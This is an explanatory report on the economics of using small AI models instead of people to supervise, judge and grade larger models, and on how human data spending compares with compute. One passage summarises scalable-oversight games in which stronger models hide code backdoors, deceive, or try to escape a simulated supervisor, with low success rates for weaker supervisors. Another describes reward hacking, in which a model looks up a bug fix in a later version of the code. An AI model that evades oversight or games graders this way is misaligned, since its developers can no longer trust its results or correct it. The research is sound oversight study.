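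On these averages, the large models recovered about 46% of the gap. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. Part of that gain came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. The large model trained on the small supervisor's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the large model trained on correct labels got wrong.

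The supervisor's model family may therefore matter as well as its size. Many of the earlier experiments with small supervisors used two models from the same family, which is convenient but may make their mistakes more alike. Developers can check this cheaply by having the supervised model judge the audit pairs too and counting how often it and the supervisor make the same mistakes.

Supervisors that make different mistakes from the models they supervise may be getting harder to find. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They compared models of similar ability, so the trend is weak evidence about a small model supervising a much larger one. The small model could make more mistakes but share fewer of them with the larger model. All these results are correlations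 from tests with known answers, and nobody has shown that they hold equally for preferences.

### How much a weaker judge can save in an audit

An LLM judge saves fewer human labels in an audit when it is no more accurate than the model under test. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that such a judge can cut the number of trusted labels needed by at most about half, whatever method the developer uses to correct the judge's bias.

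A simple case shows where the limit comes from. A model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge marks each answer right or wrong. The judge also marks 900 answers correctly, so it makes 100 mistakes. It is most useful if it catches all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 100 right ones, but even then half of its rejections are false alarms.

With unlimited free verdicts from the judge and the best linear correction, the share of human labels still needed is

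1 − (correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth)²

Here the squared correlation is 0.44, so the developer still needs 56% of the human labels. If both the model and the judge were 99% accurate, the developer would need 50.5%. As accuracy rises, the figure falls toward 50% but never below it.

A judge with the same overall accuracy can also save nothing. If it shares all the model's misconceptions, it will approve all 1,000 answers and be right 900 times, but its verdicts won't help find the wrong answers. The simple correction formula in the previous section saves nothing even in the most useful case, because the judge's error of 0.10 exceeds the variance of 0.09. Only a correction that gives the judge's verdicts less weight can save anything.

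Dorner and colleagues report that the savings they measured were even smaller than the theoretical limit. The limit is less relevant to a win rate between two similar models, because there is no single accuracy to compare with the judge's. If the two models are evenly matched, then by the same correlation formula a judge has to agree with people on more than about 85% of pairs to save over half the human labels.

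Correcting an estimate for the judge's errors also takes more human labels when the judge is less accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a minimum of roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² labels for the corrected estimate to be less biased than the uncorrected one, where q is the judge's accuracy, assumed to be the same on right and wrong answers. The minimum is 3 labels at 90% accuracy, 30 at 60% and 110 at 55%, and a precise estimate takes many more.

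A developer can't safely correct a judge's scores for a new model using error rates measured on an old one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind a correction may not hold equally well for different models. If a judge misses 5% of the old model's mistakes and 20% of the new model's, a correction based on the 5% rate will make the new model look better than it is.

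### When the stronger model tries to defeat the supervisor

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how often supervision succeeds at different capability gaps between the supervisor and the supervised model. It used four games in which one model tries to defeat another model's supervision. General capability was measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, which work like chess ratings, so a model 400 points ahead should win about 91% of comparisons. The paper then fitted how skill at supervising and skill at defeating supervision each varied with a model's rating.

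| Game | Supervisor's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge that guesses would succeed 50% of the time. The estimates also cover a chain of supervisors, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds only 73% of the time.

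Whether a better supervisor is worth paying for depends on the game. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attacker more than the supervisor, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to detect than working backdoors from weaker models.

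These rates describe supervisors facing an opponent that researchers had instructed to defeat them, not how often a small model mislabels ordinary responses. Engels and colleagues note that their games are simpler than real supervision and that they tested only single steps, so the figures for chains are calculated rather than measured. The rates matter most to a developer who wants a small supervisor to catch deliberate deception as well as judge quality.

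### Comparing the supervisor with people

A small supervisor will probably remain useful after the supervised model overtakes it. Judging work can be easier than producing it. For example, someone who could not have written a proof may still find its faulty step. Burns and colleagues also found that large models trained on smaller models' labels almost always became more accurate than their supervisors, even when they closed little of the gap to large models trained on correct labels.

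A small supervisor can also criticise an answer, which is easier than choosing the better of two. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answer and the strong model revises it. This improved the strong model both with and without further training. The weak model doesn't have to know the full answer, because the strong model can use its own knowledge to act on the criticism, but a misleading criticism can still do harm. The developer also has to pay for written comments instead of a one-word verdict.

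Human annotators face the same gap in capability, so a developer should compare a small supervisor with people who judge the same responses. Comparing it only with perfect labels can understate how close it comes to human annotators, who are the real alternative. Suppose a small model scores 60%, and a large model trained on its labels scores 62%. With perfect labels the large model would score 80%, so the small model's labels provide 10% of the possible improvement. But if human labels would raise the score only to 65%, the small model's labels provide 40% of the improvement that human labels would.

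This argument does not apply to the poor reward-modelling result of Burns and colleagues, because their correct labels for that task were human preferences. The 10% was therefore already a comparison with human supervision. However, they also tested the reward models on human preferences, and such a test favours human labels if annotators share biases.

On harder responses, people and the supervisor may both become less accurate. The next table uses assumed agreement rates and the earlier noise formula.

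| | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People agree with one another | 75% | 60% |
| Supervisor agrees with people | 70% | 58% |
| Human labels needed per perfect label | 2 | 5 |
| Supervisor's labels needed per perfect label | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Supervisor's labels needed per human label | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The supervisor's agreement with people falls by 12 points, but the value of its labels relative to human labels doesn't change. The cost of matching one perfect label rises from $2.60 to $6.50 with human labels at $1.30 each, and from about $0.03 to $0.08 with model labels at $0.0102 each. A fall in agreement therefore isn't enough reason to replace the supervisor with people.

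Unlike with a fixed supervisor model, a developer can give human annotators more time, hire specialists, or let annotators run the code and look up sources. The resulting labels cost more, but Mallen and Belrose found that larger supervised models seem to need fewer good labels to bring out what they already know. A developer that can't afford tens of thousands of careful expert labels may then be able to use a few hundred instead.

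Agreement rates can't reveal mistakes that people and the supervisor both miss. A developer can measure how many each misses by planting one known flaw in each of 100 otherwise good responses and asking both to find them. If a specialist finds 60 flaws at $26 per response and the supervisor finds 20 at one cent per response, the specialist costs about $43 per flaw found and the supervisor five cents. But the supervisor misses at least 40 flaws that the specialist catches, and it will probably miss most of them again on a second run.

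## What changes in the budgets of frontier developers

The supervisors compared so far only read two responses and picked the better one. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, still pay people for such judgments, but they increasingly buy tasks for a model to practise on, each with its own way of scoring the result. A developer can't work out what these tasks cost from the price of a preference label.

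### Tasks, graders and environments

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use this kind of training material. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which scores the model's attempt. The model works in an environment, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. The instruction might be to fix a bug, and the grader might run tests on the corrected code. For work that can't be scored with tests, the grader can be another language model that follows a rubric, a written list of criteria.

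Barber and Denain collected these prices from their interviews and an industry report:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website to practise on | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights raise the price four- to fivefold. The cost of an environment is also spread over its tasks. If a $20,000 website supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each, while a $300,000 copy of Slack with the same number of tasks would add $1,500.

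The price per judgment is much lower than the price per task, because the model attempts each task many times. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes 64 attempts per training run and five uses of each task, or 320 attempts. A task that costs $200 to $2,000 then costs $0.63 to $6.25 per attempt, in the same range as a human preference label. An expert decides once what a good result looks like, and a program or a model applies that decision 320 times, so a cheaper grader reduces only the cost of applying it.

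People also have to check the tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it easier to recruit experts than to manage them and control the quality of their work. A developer can check that a task is possible by having a second expert solve it without help. If this takes two hours at $100 an hour, it adds $200, as much as the cheapest tasks cost. Some contractors also get a language model to do the work, so the developer pays an expert's price for a model's output.

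Some suppliers openly use models for part of the checking. CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that experts at the data company write the tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the quality control. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects that all the data developers find useful will need some human input for the foreseeable future, as well as automation. Snorkel sells both, so he has an interest in this view, but it is consistent with the prices above.

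### What data companies earn

Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train and test models, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. By November, Mercor's chief executive was claiming sales of $250 million in the latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year, as reported in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

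Its competitors have grown quickly too. The Information reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, increased its annualised revenue from AI training from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion. Snorkel AI told Reuters in September that its annualised revenue had passed $350 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Annualised figures project recent sales over a full year, so they exceed what a fast-growing company has earned in the past year.

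Most of this money goes to contractors, who reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. A developer therefore pays about $150 for an hour that earns an expert $100, more than the 20% platform fee in the earlier examples would suggest.

Part of what developers pay for human data goes to computing. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. He doesn't say how much of that goes into producing or checking data. But a developer who buys "human data" may well be buying something people and models made together, without a separate price for either.

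### Does human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train that year's leading models. They added up revenue estimates for data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and divided the total by the reported cost of training models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

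The revenue total includes everything the data companies sold, whether or not it went into these models. The computing total includes only the final training run of each model, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge in a footnote. It leaves out experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models.

Those omissions are large. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of final runs at three companies, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI and stock-market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column below multiplies 3.1 by each share to show what the ratio would be if every developer in Zhu and Kang's total had that share.

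| Company | R&D computing in about one year | Share in final runs | Data cost ÷ all R&D computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.70 |

On this wider count, human data would be a large expense but a smaller one than computing. The correction relies on only three companies, and Denain and Wu's estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai have wide margins of error. Still, even the highest of the three shares brings the ratio below one.

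Suppliers' revenue is also a rough measure of what developers spend on data. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue at about $870 million, while the research firm SemiAnalysis puts it above $1.4 billion. Using the higher figure would raise their ratio, as would counting the developers' own data teams, whose work doesn't appear in any supplier's revenue. Excluding sales to customers outside this group of developers would lower it.

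Zhu and Kang's estimate of growth is harder to accept. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold. Scale AI's $870 million divided by 88 is only about $10 million, which would be a tiny sum for 2023 unless the company had hardly any business that year. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, accounts for most of the result. This suggests that the 88 is an average of companies' growth rates, not the growth of total spending.

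More recent figures also suggest a ratio below one. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates total spending with data companies at about $7 billion a year. He gives no source, but the figure is plausible because the revenues above add up to more than $5 billion. OpenAI expected its training costs to reach as much as $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The whole industry's spending on outside data would then be little more than a third of one developer's training costs. willdepue forecasts that data spending will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, assuming developers will spend a significant fraction of their computing budgets on it.

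### Two models with an assumed price for data

Zhu and Kang also compared the costs of computing and human data for individual models. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing and roughly 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, data from people would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price, those examples would cost $60,000, 167 times as much as the computing.

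The $100 is a guess, and neither total is a sum that anyone reported paying. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing if the guess were ten times too high. The price at which the two costs are equal is

$500,000 ÷ 140,000 = $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1

$360 ÷ 600 = $0.60 per example for SkyRL-SQL

An expert can't write and check a hard problem for $3.57, but a developer can spend less than that by copying a problem with a known answer from a public collection or having another model write one. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. The accusation makes it less likely that humans wrote the entire dataset for MiniMax-M1 at $100 per example, though it doesn't show where the examples came from.

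The relative size of the expense again depends on what it is compared with. An assumed $14 million is 28 times the computing cost of one reinforcement learning run, but about a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D computing in a year. That year's computing also went into other models, including a video generator, so neither comparison is quite fair.

The main limitation for someone choosing a supervisor is that Zhu and Kang compare the cost of people with the cost of training compute, not with the cost of a model that could do the people's work. At the $0.0102 that Banerjee and colleagues paid per model label, 140,000 labels would cost about $1,400 instead of $14 million. That difference is a strong motive to replace people, but it doesn't show that the replacement works, since picking the better of two chat responses is much easier than writing a hard problem with a correct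 answer.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, reach a much higher ratio because they estimate what it would have cost to pay people to write all the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low assumed wages, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Most of this text comes from books, websites, academic papers and code, and developers seldom pay for it.

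Their figure measures what developers might owe writers, while Zhu and Kang try to measure what developers pay labellers. Supervisor models can't reduce any debt to writers, because they judge responses and don't replace the text that a model first learns from. The supervisor models also learned from such text themselves.

### When one judgment takes two hours

Long pieces of work make human judgments much more expensive. Suppose an AI agent works on a software project and leaves a transcript of 500,000 tokens. An expert who needs two hours to judge it costs $200 at $100 an hour, slightly less than the $111 that Mercor's experts earn on average. A model that reads the transcript once, at the July 2026 price of Qwen-3-32B, costs

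500,000 × $0.29 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.145

A judge of that size may have to read the transcript in parts, and its written verdict adds a little to the price. But reading the whole transcript would cost $1.25 even with a model priced at $2.50 per million tokens, as GPT-4o was in early 2025.

Replacing an expert with a model here saves almost $200 per comparison, while replacing a crowdworker in the earlier example saved about $1 in pay. The expert costs about 1,400 times as much as the model, compared with 3,200 times for the crowdworker. This ratio is smaller because a model has to read every token, while an expert can skip some of the text.

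Checking the judge becomes more expensive for the same reason. Having one expert review each of 800 transcripts costs $160,000, compared with $2,900 for the earlier audit of short responses. If the developer has 10,000 transcripts to judge, the audit costs 110 times as much as the model's labels, which cost $1,450. An audit of 50 transcripts costs $10,000, but its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Even the larger audit shows only whether the model agrees with the experts, who may themselves miss a flaw in a transcript that records hours of work.

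The break-even formula still favours the model at high volumes, if its mistakes are random. Take a fixed cost of $164,000 for the audit and staff time, and a supervisor whose labels are each worth about a quarter of a human one (a k of 3.9). If each extra transcript costs $7.50 to generate, then

164,000 ÷ (200 − 3.9 × 0.145 − 2.9 × 7.50) = about 920

A developer who needs fewer than about 920 expert judgments should simply buy them.

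Developers have little choice but to use a model as the judge in reinforcement learning on such tasks. If a training run makes 64 attempts at each task, experts would charge $12,800 to judge the attempts at one task. The same judging would cost $9.28 with a model priced at $0.29 per million tokens and $80 with one priced at $2.50.

The size of the judge affects the budget more here than in ordinary labelling. Over five runs, the cheaper judge costs about $46 per task and the more expensive one $400. The $354 difference is more than the cheapest tasks cost, which is a reason to prefer a small judge, provided it can follow the work.

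### What a wrong label costs

A grader's mistakes do more damage on hard tasks. A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, so developers look for tasks it can sometimes solve. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 20 are correct. If the grader accepts all 20 and also 2% of the 980 failures, about half of its rewards go to wrong attempts, even though it is right 98% of the time. If it accepts 10% of the failures, more than four fifths do.

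Models can also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes, as they do with reward models. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one example from Barber and Denain's interviews, a model asked to fix a bug looks up the fix in a later version of the code. The interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. Achieving it often takes many rounds of revision, for programmed tests as much as for model graders.

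The first cost of a wrong label is wasted computing. Erdil and colleagues estimated how much computing one task uses. They assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, the price that customers then paid for output from the model Grok 4:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per training run

A task used in five runs consumes $2,400 of computing over its lifetime. Erdil and colleagues sell tasks of this kind and have an interest in a high figure. A customer price also includes the seller's profit, so it measures the developer's cost fairly only if the developer could have sold the same computing to customers. The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast for 2026. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that a typical attempt used 100,000 tokens, which gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs.

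These figures show when an expert's check pays for itself. Suppose checking a task takes an expert two hours and costs $200, while a model's check costs almost nothing. If a broken task wastes $2,400 of computing, the expert has to find one broken task in 12 that the model would miss:

$200 ÷ $2,400 = 8.3%

If a broken task wastes only $480, the share rises to 42%, and the developer should check a sample of tasks instead.

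Retraining costs more than one wasted task, because the developer has to repeat the whole run. The same goes for withdrawing a model after release. Labels from a model then cost more than they save if

labelling saving < extra chance of failure × cost of failure

Models trained on human labels can also fail, so the extra chance of failure is the chance with model labels minus the chance with human labels. The earlier plan for 50,000 preference pairs saved $54,350 compared with using human labels for every pair. The next table shows how small an increase in the chance of failure would cancel that saving.

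| Cost of one failure | Extra chance of failure that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| $500,000, to repeat the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1 | 10.9% |
| $10 million, for an assumed larger run | 0.54% |
| $127 million, one day of Anthropic's revenue in spring 2026 | 0.04% |

The last row estimates the loss from a fault that forces a developer to withdraw its models for a day. It uses revenue of $11.6 billion for April to June 2026, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The real loss might be lower, because subscribers may not get their money back and some customers would return the next day. It could be much higher, because the figure doesn't include harm to the people who used the model.

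An audit of 800 pairs cannot detect whether one kind of label raises the risk of failure by 0.04 percentage points. For a developer with that much at stake, a saving of $54,350 is too small to determine which kind to use. The developer can afford to add human checks wherever they might prevent a failure.

The calculation is different for a small developer, which can try the cheap labels first as long as it tests the model before releasing it. If repeating a run costs $360, as for SkyRL-SQL, then even if the first run were certain to fail, repeating it would cancel only a small part of what the cheap labels saved.

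### What developers have disclosed

Denain and Wu note that companies rarely say how they divide their spending on computing. MiniMax and Z.ai gave totals for R&D computing because they were about to sell shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 filing that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, but that sum covers both training its models and running them for customers. Mercor received roughly $560 million from all makers of foundation models in the same six months, about 6% of Anthropic's total.

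Much of the evidence on human data spending comes from suppliers and news reports. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Its actual spending may have differed. MiniMax published how much computing and roughly how many examples it used in MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning, but Zhu and Kang found no explicit labelling costs in its report. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house, where suppliers' revenues do not reflect it.

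AI feedback can be even harder to see in a budget. When a developer pays a data company for labels, the cost counts as data spending. When its own model produces them, the cost becomes part of R&D computing, which in Denain and Wu's breakdown includes generating synthetic data. Replacing people with a model therefore lowers data spending and raises computing spending. A falling ratio of data costs to computing costs could mean that developers rely less on human judgment, or that they are training larger models.

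Automatic checks have limits even for coding tasks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many different solutions can pass the tests, though some make better engineering choices than others. Barber and Denain don't report how large the grading models are, so their interviews don't show whether frontier developers use graders smaller than the models they train. Barber and Denain also treat training on human preferences and Constitutional AI as separate from this market, often involving different people. High spending on environments therefore doesn't mean that developers have stopped using preference labels.
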